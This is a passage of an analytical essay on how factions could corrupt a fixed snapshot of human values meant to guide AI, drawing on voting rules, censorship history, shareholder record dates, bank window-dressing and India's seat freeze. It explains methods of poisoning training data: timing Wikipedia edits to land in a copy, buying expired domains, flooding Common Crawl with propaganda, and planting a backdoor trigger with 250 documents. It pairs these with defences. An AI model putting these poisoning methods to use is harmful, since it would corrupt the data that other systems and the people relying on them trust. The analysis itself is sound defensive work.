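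Separate votes can also badly hurt minorities. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer to restrict a ritual that is central to the lives of 10 others. An AI that follows a random rater will side with the majority nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, choosing a rater at random this way achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible benefit.

They found much smaller losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, accident dilemmas and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 participants in a larger project. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes that project, which surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which considerations counted in an option's favour but differed over how much each one mattered. A snapshot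 that covered religion or the treatment of animals might produce sharper conflicts.

An organiser could protect minorities by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. But then people have a reason to overstate how badly a decision would hurt them.

### What strategyproof rules leave open

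A strategyproof rule gives people a reason to report the values they have, however they came to hold them. Someone whose view on basic income shifted by 21 points after talking to a chatbot would honestly report the new view.

These rules also do not stop false respondents. If the three ratings above are 3, 6 and 6, and a faction adds two fake respondents who both answer 0, the median falls from 6 to 3. The plain median lacks a separate property that Conitzer and colleagues describe, false-name-proofness, which means that nobody gains by taking part under several names.

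Under any of these rules, the organiser can still choose the options, word the questions and decide how much weight each person's answers get. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting the weights concentrates power in whoever does it, and they leave open who that should be. Groups are also weighted in ordinary RLHF, though less visibly, because a group that supplies more of the raters has more influence.

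Factions can also trade votes. Suppose three equal factions each have one proposal, and a majority vote decides each proposal separately. Each faction gains 10 if its own proposal passes and loses 6 for each other proposal that passes. If everyone votes honestly, all three proposals fail. But if two factions agree to vote for each other's proposals, both pass. Those factions gain 4 each and the third loses 12. Strategyproofness does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that no voter can gain by lying without coordinating with others.

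Either faction would do even better by breaking the deal, so each needs a way to check the other's votes. A secret ballot makes that difficult, but publishing everyone's answers without names, so that outsiders can check the organiser's calculations, would make it easier. With hundreds of questions, a faction could tell its members to answer some unimportant ones in an agreed pattern, and its partner could then look for that pattern in the published data.

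## Controlling what enters the archive

An organiser could also build a snapshot without asking people about their values. Books, letters, court rulings and online arguments already contain a great deal about what people value, and an AI could try to work out their values from those texts. But a collection of texts doesn't count each person once, because one person can write a thousand documents while most people write very little that an archive would keep.

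Suppose the archive holds 10,000 documents about copying minds into computers. Of these, 5,200 favour it and 4,800 oppose it, and an AI takes the more common view as the public's. Opponents can reverse the result by adding 401 documents that oppose copying or deleting 401 that favour it. Altering documents would take only 201 changes, because each one removes a document from one side and adds it to the other. A capable AI would do more than count, but it still has to learn what people think from the texts it has. Topics that few people write about are the easiest to distort. If there were only 100 documents, split 52 to 48, five new ones would be enough.

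The best evidence on such tampering comes from the text and images that developers use to train AI.

### Edits that outlast their correction

Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site. Instead, it publishes scheduled copies of the whole encyclopedia, and many AI systems have trained on those. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live site within minutes, but Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a malicious edit stays in a copy for good if it is on the page when the copy is made. At the time, the copying was predictable enough for someone to time an edit so that it would be included.

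Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the copy of Wikipedia for 6.5% of English articles. In other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 they examined were more exposed than English. AI systems for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text to train on. The researchers worked only from public records of past edits and made none themselves. They thought rates this high were unlikely in practice, since Wikipedia can block attackers and limit how fast they edit. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

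A bad edit in one of these copies does limited harm if it has been corrected by the next one. A value snapshot is taken only once, so a correction made even an hour later has no effect on it.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't tell when a given article's turn will come. If moderators take Δ hours on average to undo a bad edit, and the copying lasts T hours, the share of articles protected from a single edit is about

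$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T}$$

On English Wikipedia, Δ was about 2.5 hours, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of articles. In effect, each article gets its own small secret cutoff. Spreading the copying works less well if the attacker uses fresh accounts to restore the edit each time a moderator removes it.

The other defence is a holding period. Wikipedia would make the copy, wait, apply any corrections trusted moderators had made in the meantime, and then release it. With a wait of one day instead of five minutes, moderators would catch 90% of bad edits instead of 50%. Only trusted moderators could make these corrections, because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete good material. In a snapshot of human values, the moderators would be the last people able to change the record, so factions would try hard to get their own members appointed. An organiser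 could reduce that danger by letting moderators restore earlier wording but not add anything new.

Both defences depend on someone recognising a bad edit. Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers might choose quiet articles, languages with few moderators, or changes that look valid to a human reader. Bad edits are hard to recognise almost anywhere in an archive of values, because a volunteer can check the date of a battle but has no similar way to check whether an essayist who ranks loyalty above fairness really believes that.

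### Lists of links

Many image collections for training AI contain only captions and web addresses, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Each developer downloads the pictures later. By then some of the web domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and replace the pictures. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections. Older collections were more exposed, but one was vulnerable on the day of its release because some domains had expired while its makers compiled it, which took nearly a year. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used this method and found none.

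The maintainer of a collection can guard against altered files by publishing a cryptographic hash for each item, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing even one letter or pixel changes the code, and the downloading program discards any file whose code doesn't match. The maintainers of six collections added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them.

A strict hash check rejects harmless changes along with attacks. One collection from 2018 listed 3.3 million images, and 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those still matched the originals, so a strict check would have discarded more than 60% of the surviving images, many of which had probably only been resized or compressed. A looser kind of hash tolerates small changes, but attackers can fool it. Hashes also give no protection unless someone checks them. Two older collections already had hashes,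 but nearly all the programs people used to download those collections ignored them.

An organiser can avoid most of these problems by storing copies of the documents and hashing each one on the day it is collected. This would cost more, and the organiser would need permission, or a new law, to keep copyrighted and private material indefinitely.

### Flooding the web

A faction can get its views into an archive by publishing enough pages of its own, without tampering with other people's. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examines how much of this material has reached Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw on for training text. The archive held 37 articles from the network's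 English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab concluded that training data "has already been compromised" and that the volume of propaganda will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than for the first. Common Crawl adds roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release, so 40,000 articles would make up only one in 50,000 items even if they all appeared in a single release. Developers also filter what they take from Common Crawl.

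To find out what a model had absorbed, DFRLab gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. The model was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on text up to December 2023. Most of the Pravda material is newer than that, so the test could not cover it. DFRLab tried older campaigns instead, with mixed results:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
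|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 times in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Empty pages, because the crawler could not load the text | Not reproduced |
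| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, carried by sites linked to Glassbridge | Full text | Reproduced almost word for word |

Getting into the archive was therefore not enough, and success depended partly on luck. The Glassbridge firms seem to have undermined their own efforts through their choice of web design. The test also measures memory rather than agreement, so a model that can recite RT's article might still call it false when asked.

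DFRLab also points to an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model with 13 billion parameters. But that experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing which of two values a model attributes to people may take far more documents when millions of others express a view on the same subject.

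In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a paper in a Harvard Kennedy School journal. They put 13 questions to four popular chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but used them to support a false claim in only four. The paper also criticised NewsGuard's report for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

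All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a chatbot searching the web finds only unreliable ones. They would expect citations across all kinds of questions if Russia had successfully groomed the models. They call their study preliminary, and its 13 questions can't establish much about chatbots in general.

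The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots that search the web as they answer, while DFRLab examined the archive that later models will learn from. The network may well have put a lot of text into the archive but so far had little effect on what chatbots tell people. The archive matters more for a snapshot because a company can block a bad website from its chatbot's search results in an afternoon, but if a custodian has to treat a closed archive as final, the website's text stays in it.

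Data voids are also a larger problem for a snapshot than for a chatbot. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets them, since it copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject, whether or not Western media cover it. But a faction preparing for a cutoff could focus on neglected subjects. Few people have written about how to divide resources among copied minds or who should own other galaxies, so a few thousand well-made essays might make up most of the archive's material on such questions. Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting journalism and research to fill the gaps, but anything written after the cutoff would not enter the archive.

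DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out harmful material before training. This is sensible for a developer. In a snapshot, though, filtering protects the archive from outsiders but gives more power over it to whoever runs the filter, because they have to decide which documents are propaganda and which are sincere opinions that happen to suit a government.

### Collectors who also destroy

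In 1772, the Qianlong emperor of China ordered officials to search the provinces for valuable works. The result was the *Siku Quanshu*, or *Complete Library in Four Sections*, the largest book collection in the country's history. According to *Badly Wanted, but Not for Reading* (Wang, 2007), the compilers considered 13,254 titles. They copied 3,461 in full and listed another 6,793 by title only. They rejected or destroyed about 3,000, mainly for political reasons.

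The emperor belonged to the Manchu minority and worried about his dynasty's claim to rule a largely Han Chinese population. Bai, Jia and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship*, found that the heaviest bans fell on chronicle histories, imperial decrees, military strategy and religion. One banned book recorded battles against the dynasty's troops. The search for good books also helped the censors, because local officials sent what they found to a central office that decided what to preserve and what to ban. Officials could help their careers by confiscating more books. Most owners of banned books went unpunished, but in a few cases the state executed authors, editors or publishers and members of their families.

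Many historians describe the emperor's whole project as a censorship campaign, while others see a literary project that coincided with largely separate acts of censorship. The compilers did rescue some works, and Wang notes that they pieced together 522 rare books from excerpts in an older encyclopedia and put 385 of them in the library. Even an organiser with honest aims would give its staff the opportunity to suppress documents, since someone who gathers every copy of a document can also destroy it.

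The bans also discouraged new books. Bai and colleagues studied about 161,000 titles in 50 categories, published between the 1660s and the 1940s. Before the bans, the categories had followed similar trends. In the seven decades afterwards, a category whose share of banned books was one standard deviation higher had about 18% fewer titles. Most of the decline came from books unlike the banned ones, as cautious publishers left the more heavily censored categories. The categories recovered after 1840 as the state lost control, first along the coast and the Yangtze River and in the ports that foreign powers had forced open.

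A snapshot taken from Chinese books in 1830 would have shown little interest in religion or military strategy. Writing on these subjects later recovered, which suggests that much of the interest had survived, although wars and contact with foreigners probably gave people new reasons to write about them. An AI that read only the 1830 archive could not tell whether the public had lost interest or was afraid to write. A modern government could create the same gap by punishing a few writers in the years before a cutoff, without tampering with the archive. Even an honest organiser might cause some of this gap, because people may write more carefully once they know that an AI will read their words for ever.

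Nobody had to take their values from the emperor's library, which is an important difference from a value snapshot. People kept changing their minds, and once the state weakened they published what they thought. A permanent snapshot would miss any such recovery after the cutoff.

### Rewriting the sources

A company that trains AI models can change its own copy of the world's writing. In June 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user that more political violence had come from the right than from the left since 2016. According to Gold, in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*, Grok cited government data, but Musk called the answer false and accused Grok of parroting the media. Within three days, Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reports, he wrote that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing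 information and deleting errors", and then retrain the model on the result.

He also asked the public for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, and some of the suggestions denied the Holocaust. According to TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*, he described the method on a podcast that September. Grok takes a page from Wikipedia, a book or a website, identifies what is true, half-true, false or missing, and writes a corrected version.

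One public result of this approach is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok that xAI launched in October 2025. Paoli (2025) noted in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source* that many of its articles cite Wikipedia, which Musk wants to replace. By January 2026 other companies' chatbots were citing Grokipedia in some of their answers, so one company's edits can spread to its competitors' products. But the website's existence doesn't establish how much of the training text for later versions of Grok came from such rewriting.

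Musk justified rewriting by saying that models learn "far too much garbage" from uncorrected data. Every large developer filters its data to some extent. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk dismissed from Twitter in 2022, told Axios that other companies were already having similar conversations in private. She thought changing the training data would be fairly expensive. Companies can steer a model more cheaply by rewarding the answers they like after the main training.

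Correcting the facts in a record of values can distort the values, because people's values often rest on their factual beliefs. Suppose that a thousand letters in the archive oppose a vaccine because their writers think it causes infertility. If an editor removes the false claim, the letters no longer give a reason for opposing the vaccine, and the AI may discount them. If the editor also "corrects" the conclusion, the archive will record a thousand people as supporting a vaccine they opposed. Yudkowsky's CEV makes the same kind of correction in the case of Fred, who wants a diamond but is mistaken about which box holds it. But CEV does so as a stated step, after the AI has learned what Fred believes. If the archive has been rewritten, nobody can find out what Fred originally thought or check whether the editor understood him.

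Rewriting by AI also undermines the purpose of a snapshot, because an AI would already have revised what people wrote.

### What hashes and independent copies can prove

Hashes are most useful once the archive has closed. On the day of the cutoff, the organiser could compute a hash for each document and another for the complete list of hashes, then publish the list's hash in newspapers and government records around the world. Centuries later, anyone with a copy of the archive could repeat the calculation. If the result matched, the copy would be identical to the archive at the cutoff. If it didn't, the individual hashes would show which documents had changed. Somebody would need to compute new hashes with stronger methods from time to time, before advances in mathematics or computing made the old ones easy to forge.

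A hash can expose damage but not repair it, so the archive also needs copies. Scribes made seven copies of the emperor's library. According to Wang, wars destroyed three and badly damaged a fourth. Another copy changed hands repeatedly in the early twentieth century, and when it returned to Manchuria in 1925, many volumes were damaged or missing. Officials there replaced them with copies made from the set in Beijing's Forbidden City.

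Copies and hashes are much stronger together. Suppose seven custodians each have a 10% chance of losing or altering their copy, and these failures are independent. If the original hash is public, a single good copy is enough, because anyone can identify it. The archive is lost only if all seven fail, and the chance of that is

$$0.1^7 = 0.0000001$$

or one in ten million. Without the hash, people who found that the copies disagreed would probably trust the majority, so four custodians who made the same change could pass off a false version. The chance that at least four of the seven fail is about one in 370.

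Both figures assume that the custodians fail independently. If one government can give orders to all seven custodians, and there is a 10% chance that it will want to change the archive, the chance of losing the original returns to 10%. Custodians in rival countries, with different laws and software, would be safer than seven branches of one institution.

These protections cover only what the organiser puts in the archive. The emperor's seven copies all contained the same selection, so none could restore the roughly 3,000 works that the compilers had rejected. Similarly, a hash check detects changes made to a letter after it was hashed, so it would not reveal that the letter was forged before then.

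Public logs could protect part of the earlier stage. Carlini and colleagues proposed them for training data, so that a maintainer couldn't secretly give different versions to different users. An organiser could also enter the hash of every submitted document in such a log and give each author a receipt. An author whose document was missing from the finished archive could then prove that the organiser had received it. The log would also stop anyone from backdating a document invented after the cutoff. But nobody could use it to check who wrote a document or whether they meant it, so 40,000 propaganda articles would all get valid receipts. The log would also omit books that publishers were too frightened to print.

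Storing more copies can make an early mistake harder to fix. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Takes On Wikipedia With AI-Powered Grokipedia Launch* reports that Musk has said he wants to put copies of Grokipedia, "etched in a stable oxide", in orbit and on the Moon and Mars. Such copies would be very hard to alter, both for a rival and for anyone trying to correct a mistake. An organiser who wanted an edited archive could at least keep the unedited sources beside it, with their own hashes and different custodians, so that people could later see what the editor had changed.

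## Choosing and announcing the date

Most of the attacks described so far depend on timing. An advertising campaign that peaks a week late has no effect on the snapshot, and neither does a batch of copied minds that its owner switches on the day after. What a faction can achieve therefore depends partly on when it learns the cutoff date. An organiser can announce a date in advance, keep it secret, average people's answers over a long period, or pick a date that has already passed. Companies and regulators have tried or proposed versions of all four, though with much less at stake.

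### Announced dates

Shares trade all day, so a company has to set a record date before each shareholder vote. Only people who own shares on that date can vote, and they keep the vote even if they sell the next morning. In the United States, the meeting usually takes place about eight weeks after the record date.

An investor can get extra votes by borrowing shares for the day. The lending market exists mainly for short sellers, who sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less, but a loan also transfers the vote. The lender still bears any change in the share price, so the borrower can vote on the company's future without a financial stake in it.

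*Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues, 2007) examined share loans by a large American custodian bank, which looks after shares for other investors, around 6,764 record dates in 1998 and 1999. The bank had lent out an average of 0.22% of a company's shares on surrounding days and 0.275% on the record date, an increase of a quarter. Among the 3,000 or so largest companies, the increase was almost twice as big in percentage points.

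The extra votes were practically free. Borrowing $1 million in shares cost about $8 a day on average, and less than a dollar more on the record date. Christoffersen and colleagues think many owners don't know how to vote and are happy to let a better-informed investor do it. Lending rose more at companies where investors seemed unequally informed, and more at poor performers when the vote was close. In Britain, lending rose less when an insurers' association had warned that a proposal broke its standards, perhaps because owners then knew how to vote.

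Vote borrowing may be less harmless than this explanation suggests, because the lender has no control over who gets the vote. British Land, a property company, accused a dissident shareholder, Laxey Partners, of borrowing 90% of the shares it was about to vote with. The bank's records also don't show how the borrowers voted, so Christoffersen and colleagues could establish only that shareholder proposals did better, and management proposals did worse, where there was more borrowing.

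Announcing the date also gives defenders warning. *The Role of Institutional Investors in Voting* reports that large investors withhold shares from lending, or recall shares they have lent, so that they can vote them. They do this more at companies with poor results or weak governance. The jump in lending is net of these recalls.

The main lesson for a snapshot is that announcing the date makes temporary changes cheap. A faction could, for example, rent addresses for a month so that people qualify as residents. The $8 figure from shareholder voting is a poor guide to what a faction would pay, though, because most shareholder votes are routine and the losing side can try again next year.

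### Secret dates

Secrecy should make such tricks much harder. The 4-point campaign in the earlier example put a view ahead for only one week. If the organiser secretly picks a day from a 52-week period, such a campaign has about a one in 52 chance of success, and staying ahead all year would take about 26 times as much persuasion. But anyone who learns the date needs only one campaign, so the secret is very valuable.

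American companies do something similar when they set a record date, the day on which share ownership determines who can vote. Fos and Holderness (2023), in *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders*, collected 114,368 record dates between 1996 and 2018 and found that companies announced 91% of them only after the date had passed. Ordinary investors who wanted more votes therefore usually learned of the deadline too late to buy shares.

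The New York Stock Exchange requires companies to report a record date at least ten days ahead, and it sells this information to investors who subscribe. For 81.4% of 11,576 meetings between 2010 and 2018, subscribers learned the record date before it passed and the public learned it afterwards.

In 2015 the investor Nelson Peltz and three colleagues sought seats on the board of DuPont, a chemical company. On 6 March the stock exchange told subscribers that the record date would be 17 March. Trading in DuPont shares doubled that day, from 3.7 million to 7.6 million, and reached 16.5 million on the record date. The public learned the date on 23 March. Peltz lost, but would have won a seat if any one of the three largest shareholders had switched sides.

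DuPont's share price also fell by about 8% over the record date and the day before. Fos and Holderness interpret this fall as the price of a vote, since anyone who bought later got a share without the vote. The 8% probably overstates that price, because a bank downgraded the shares on the first of those two days. Fos and Holderness also chose DuPont because it was an extreme case. Across their whole sample, prices fell by an average of 0.66% when dissident shareholders' proposals were on the ballot. That is still far more than borrowers paid in the earlier study, which averaged over thousands of routine votes.

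Secrecy did keep one very experienced investor from voting. In 2018 the chief executive of AmTrust, an insurance company, wanted to buy out the other shareholders, many of whom thought the offer too low. The board set a record date of 5 April but left it blank in a document it filed four days later. Carl Icahn began buying shares on 26 April and eventually held 9.4% of the company. AmTrust revealed the date on 4 May, and Icahn, who had bought too late to vote, sued. The company later raised its offer, and the deal went through.

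AmTrust's managers, who were on one side of the dispute, knew the date throughout. Managers also decide when to announce the date. Fos and Holderness found that companies announced it late for 92% of regular meetings but only 55% of contested ones. Proposals from dissident shareholders failed 45.5% of the time when the company announced the date early, compared with 27.4% when it announced late, though the difference shrinks to about six percentage points in their regressions. Fos and Holderness suggest that managers announce early when they want small shareholders, who tend to support management, to vote. An organiser with its own views could similarly tell its allies about a cutoff, or publicise it only when publicity would help its side.

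There may have been other leaks. American companies must tell brokers about a record date at least 20 trading days ahead, and Christoffersen and colleagues concluded that the information was widely available. In the DuPont and AmTrust cases, Fos and Holderness found no unusual trading when brokers were notified and no sign that brokers passed the news on, though two cases are too few to settle the matter. The more people an organiser needs to prepare a snapshot, the harder it will be to keep the date secret.

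An organiser can prevent anyone from leaking or selling the date by choosing it after collecting the answers. It would collect answers every day for a year and then pick one of those days in a public lottery. Copying an archive in random order works in a similar way if nobody can predict the order. People might still object to being bound by a day they didn't know would count, but they would at least know the period and the rules.

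The lottery still gives a faction that campaigns for one week a small chance of winning everything. The organiser already has answers for the whole year, so it could use all of them.

### Averages

Bank regulators have moved towards averaging because banks adjusted their balance sheets to look better on the day they were measured. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, gives the largest banks a score for how much damage their failure would do. Banks with higher scores must be able to absorb larger losses. For years, the scores depended mostly on figures from the last day of the financial year.

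A bank can lower its score by shrinking some of its business for a few days around that date, a practice called window-dressing. The ECB (2023), the eurozone's central bank, pointed out that this also raises other banks' scores, because the scores are relative. In a snapshot that records each view's share of support, a temporary gain for one side is likewise a loss for the others.

Some year-end dips may reflect lower customer demand for bank services rather than manipulation. According to Central Banking's *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, research by the Committee attributed about half of the year-end shrinkage it examined to window-dressing. People's opinions might also vary over the year without any manipulation. They could answer questions about generosity or duty differently during a religious festival or just after an election, and a snapshot taken on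 a single date would preserve that mood permanently.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed basing most of the figures on averages over the year. It considered averaging daily, month-end or quarter-end values. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2024), a legal blog, the Committee saw benefits in daily values because they would remove the incentive for window-dressing.

The campaign example shows why the number of measurements matters. Suppose the organiser asks people n times a year, on known dates, and a fraction f of any change in opinion survives from one date to the next. One point of persuasion just before a measurement adds 1 point to that result, f to the next, f² to the one after, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − f). To raise the year's average by 2 points, from 48% to a tie, the faction therefore needs

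$$2n(1-f)$$

points of persuasion in total. With an effect that halves every week, this gives:

| Dates on which the organiser asks | Persuasion needed for a tie, in points |
|---|---|
| One day | 2 |
| Each quarter-end | 8 |
| Each month-end | 23 |
| Every day | 69 |

Quarter-end figures offer little protection because the faction can stop persuading people between quarter-ends. With daily figures, it has to persuade people all year, which costs about 34 times as much as one push before a single date.

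Averaging works much less well against persuasion that lasts. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues implies that the effect of a conversation with an AI halves roughly every three and a half months, if the fading was steady. At that rate, a faction that holds its conversations just before the year begins needs only about 5 points for a tie, even if the organiser asks every day. If the change is permanent, the faction needs 2 points, the same as for a single date.

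Averaging also gives little weight to honest arguments made late. If 12% of people change their minds for good reasons at the start of the final month, and never change back, the average rises by only one percentage point. A longer averaging period would limit manipulation more, but the result would lag further behind what people think.

*Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price*, an article on Risk.net, says the reform could reduce the amount of business banks can do. A year-long snapshot would have a similar drawback. It would tire the public, because factions would have to campaign for twelve months instead of a week. A fresh random sample each day would at least spare individuals from answering more than once.

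Daily figures can also expose manipulation. Regulators noticed window-dressing by comparing the end of the year with the rest of it. An organiser with only one day's answers has nothing to compare them with, but a year of answers would show a sudden jump in support, which the organiser could investigate before the record became final.

### Dates in the past

A cutoff date that has already passed would seem to remove the incentive to campaign, because nobody can campaign retroactively. American fishery managers have long used past cutoffs for this reason. When too many boats are chasing the same fish, managers may decide to give future permits or quotas only to boats with a history of catching them. If they announced this plan without a past cutoff, owners would rush to build a history, and the overfishing would get worse.

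A regional fishery council starts by publishing a control date, often the date of the notice itself, and warns that anyone who enters the fishery afterwards may not qualify. The council can then spend years on the details without setting off a rush to enter. The warning isn't binding, because the council can later choose a different date or abandon the plan, so some owners may still enter in the hope of qualifying.

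The dispute over Pacific whiting shows how such a date can become outdated. The West Coast's fishery council set a control date of November 2003 for its trawl fishery, but the quota system began only in 2011. Regulators based vessels' shares on catches up to 2003 but let processing companies count 2004 as well. Businesses that had relied on more recent activity sued. A federal judge ordered the regulators to reconsider, but they kept the same dates, and an appeals court upheld their decision in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (2016). The control date was meant to stop a rush for fish, but companies fought over it because moving it by a year or two would have shifted valuable quota between them.

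A control date also works only where there are good records. Fishers and processors had already reported their catches, but nobody in 2015 asked a random sample of humanity how to treat copied minds. A backdated snapshot would have to rely on old surveys and texts, and an AI would have to guess the rest. People could also forge old documents, unless someone had logged the genuine ones at the time.

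The larger problem is that everyone can look up what past opinion was. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples. Some of its results are:

| Poll | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% |
| May 2010 | 44% |
| May 2011 | 53% |
| December 2011 | 48% |
| May 2012 | 50% |
| November 2012 | 53% |
| May 2023 | 71% |
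| May 2025 | 68% |

A snapshot dated 2010 or earlier would have recorded a majority against same-sex marriage, and one dated 2013 or later would have recorded a majority in favour. Between May 2011 and November 2012, the result would have depended on the month. Each poll covers only about a thousand people, so much of that variation may be chance, but that month's result would still have been recorded as the answer.

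Opponents of same-sex marriage would want an early date, and supporters would choose 2023 over 2025. Neither side would have to persuade, bribe or deceive anyone. By Yudkowsky's measure, an organiser who can choose any of the past 30 years has up to 4.9 bits of influence, three times what he would allow. The real figure is lower because neighbouring years are often alike, but this is still a lot of influence for someone who already knows the results.

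Setting a future date keeps factions from knowing the results, but they can still use trends to predict them. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 26 points between 1996 and May 2011, or about 1.7 points a year. Supporters in 2008 could have gained more by delaying a snapshot for five years than from most advertising campaigns, while opponents would have wanted it immediately. A faction could cause delay by suing the organiser or demanding another round of consultation. If the cutoff were the last moment before AI far exceeds human ability, the companies building AI could bring it forward or postpone it. Waiting is also risky because trends can reverse, as the slight fall in support for same-sex marriage since 2023 suggests.

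### India's frozen seats

For half a century, India has divided seats in the lower house of parliament among its states by their populations at a past date. Its constitution originally required the country to redivide the seats by population after every census. In 1976 parliament froze each state's share at the level set by the 1971 census. Patel (2026), in *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*, explains that the government was encouraging family planning and didn't want states to lose seats for succeeding at it. The freeze was due to end after the 2001 census, but that year parliament extended it until the first census after 2026.

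The freeze worked like a control date in fishing, because a state could no longer gain seats by growing. It also made votes unequal. If two states had the same population in 1971, and the first has since doubled while the second has tripled, a vote in the first now counts for one and a half times as much as a vote in the second. Birth rates have fallen furthest in the south, so southern states benefit from the old date, while faster-growing northern states would gain from a new one.

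As the end of the freeze approached, states again had a reason to increase their populations. In March 2025 M. K. Stalin, then chief minister of the southern state of Tamil Nadu, urged newlyweds to have children soon because seats would depend on population. "Only if we have more people will we get more MPs," he said (Chithra 2025, *'Have Children Quickly'*). He had earlier joked that couples should have 16 children. Chandrababu Naidu, chief minister of neighbouring Andhra Pradesh, proposed allowing only people with at least two children to stand in local elections, DW reported.

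Besides seats, Naidu cited the south's low fertility rate, which he put at 1.6 children per woman, according to ThePrint. In *Why South India Wants More Babies*, Vasudevan (2026) describes newer measures, including proposed cash payments in Andhra Pradesh for third and fourth children, and concludes that the change is partly political but its underlying causes are demographic.

Such appeals can't change a census much when it is only a year or two away. If births each year equal 1.2% of a state's population, raising them by a tenth for two years would add about 0.24% to the population. The appeals are better evidence that politicians are tempted to influence an upcoming count than that they can. Opinion can change much faster than population, so a faction would have a better chance of influencing a value snapshot.

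In 2026 the government tried to settle the terms before the next census could end the freeze. A first bill to enlarge the lower house failed in April because it needed a two-thirds majority and won only 298 votes to 230. The second version gives every state 50% more seats, caps the house, which now has 543 members, at 850, and keeps each state's share frozen until 2051. It passed the lower house on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, ten more than it needed, according to Prokerala's *Rajya Sabha* (2026).

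The upper house approved it two days later. At least half the state legislatures must still agree to the enlargement. The Express Tribune's *India's parliament approves landmark bills to expand legislatures, redraw electoral map* (2026) calls this a formality because the governing alliance has enough votes. Naidu supports the change and says it protects the south's 23.76% share of seats, according to Sruti's *Chandrababu Naidu Backs Women's Quota Bill* (2026).

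If the states agree, the 1971 census will determine the balance between states for 80 years, although the original freeze was meant to last about 25. Neither side has had to defend its preferred date on grounds of self-interest, because each can cite a principle that leads to its preferred census. As Patel points out, the constitution supports both the principle that votes should count equally and the principle that states shouldn't lose power for following national policy.

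The law uses a newer date for constituency boundaries within each state. Officials will redraw them according to the latest published census, which means 2011 unless the 2027 figures come out first. Opposition parties accuse the government of using this to reshape constituencies in its favour, which it denies. The choice of census can therefore still be disputed after the states' shares are fixed.

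India's freeze sets how many seats each state gets, but voters can still change their opinions. Parliament can also revise the freeze, as it has just done. A backdated value snapshot would lock in the opinions themselves, including any that people later regretted.

### Matching the method to the threat

An organiser doesn't have to use one date for everything. Past dates work best for deciding who counts, because a faction can't add residents, members or digital minds to last year's register if the register was sound. The organiser could use the day it announces the project as this date, as fishery councils often do, which would give factions little time to react and the organiser no list of old results to choose from. The organiser could still delay the announcement until the register suited it, so someone else should control the timing. It would also need exceptions for people an old register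 wrongly left out, and for children born since.

For opinions, sampling daily for a year is the best defence against short bursts of advertising. The year should begin after the announcement, so that nobody can choose a year whose results they have already seen, and the organiser should commit to its dates in advance so that a losing faction can't get an extension. AI persuasion with lasting effects needs other remedies, such as the right to reply, because no choice of date will remove those effects.

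If daily collection is too expensive, a lottery among possible dates is safer than a secret date, as long as the date is drawn after the answers are collected. A secret date makes sense only when very few people need to know it and none of them cares about the result, which is hard to imagine for a record of everyone's values.

A single announced date is the easiest to explain and gives everyone the same warning, so it suits an election that voters will soon repeat. To use one for a permanent snapshot, the organiser would have to be confident that no faction could buy, borrow or persuade enough supporters to hold a majority for just that day.

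## How a winning faction can entrench its values

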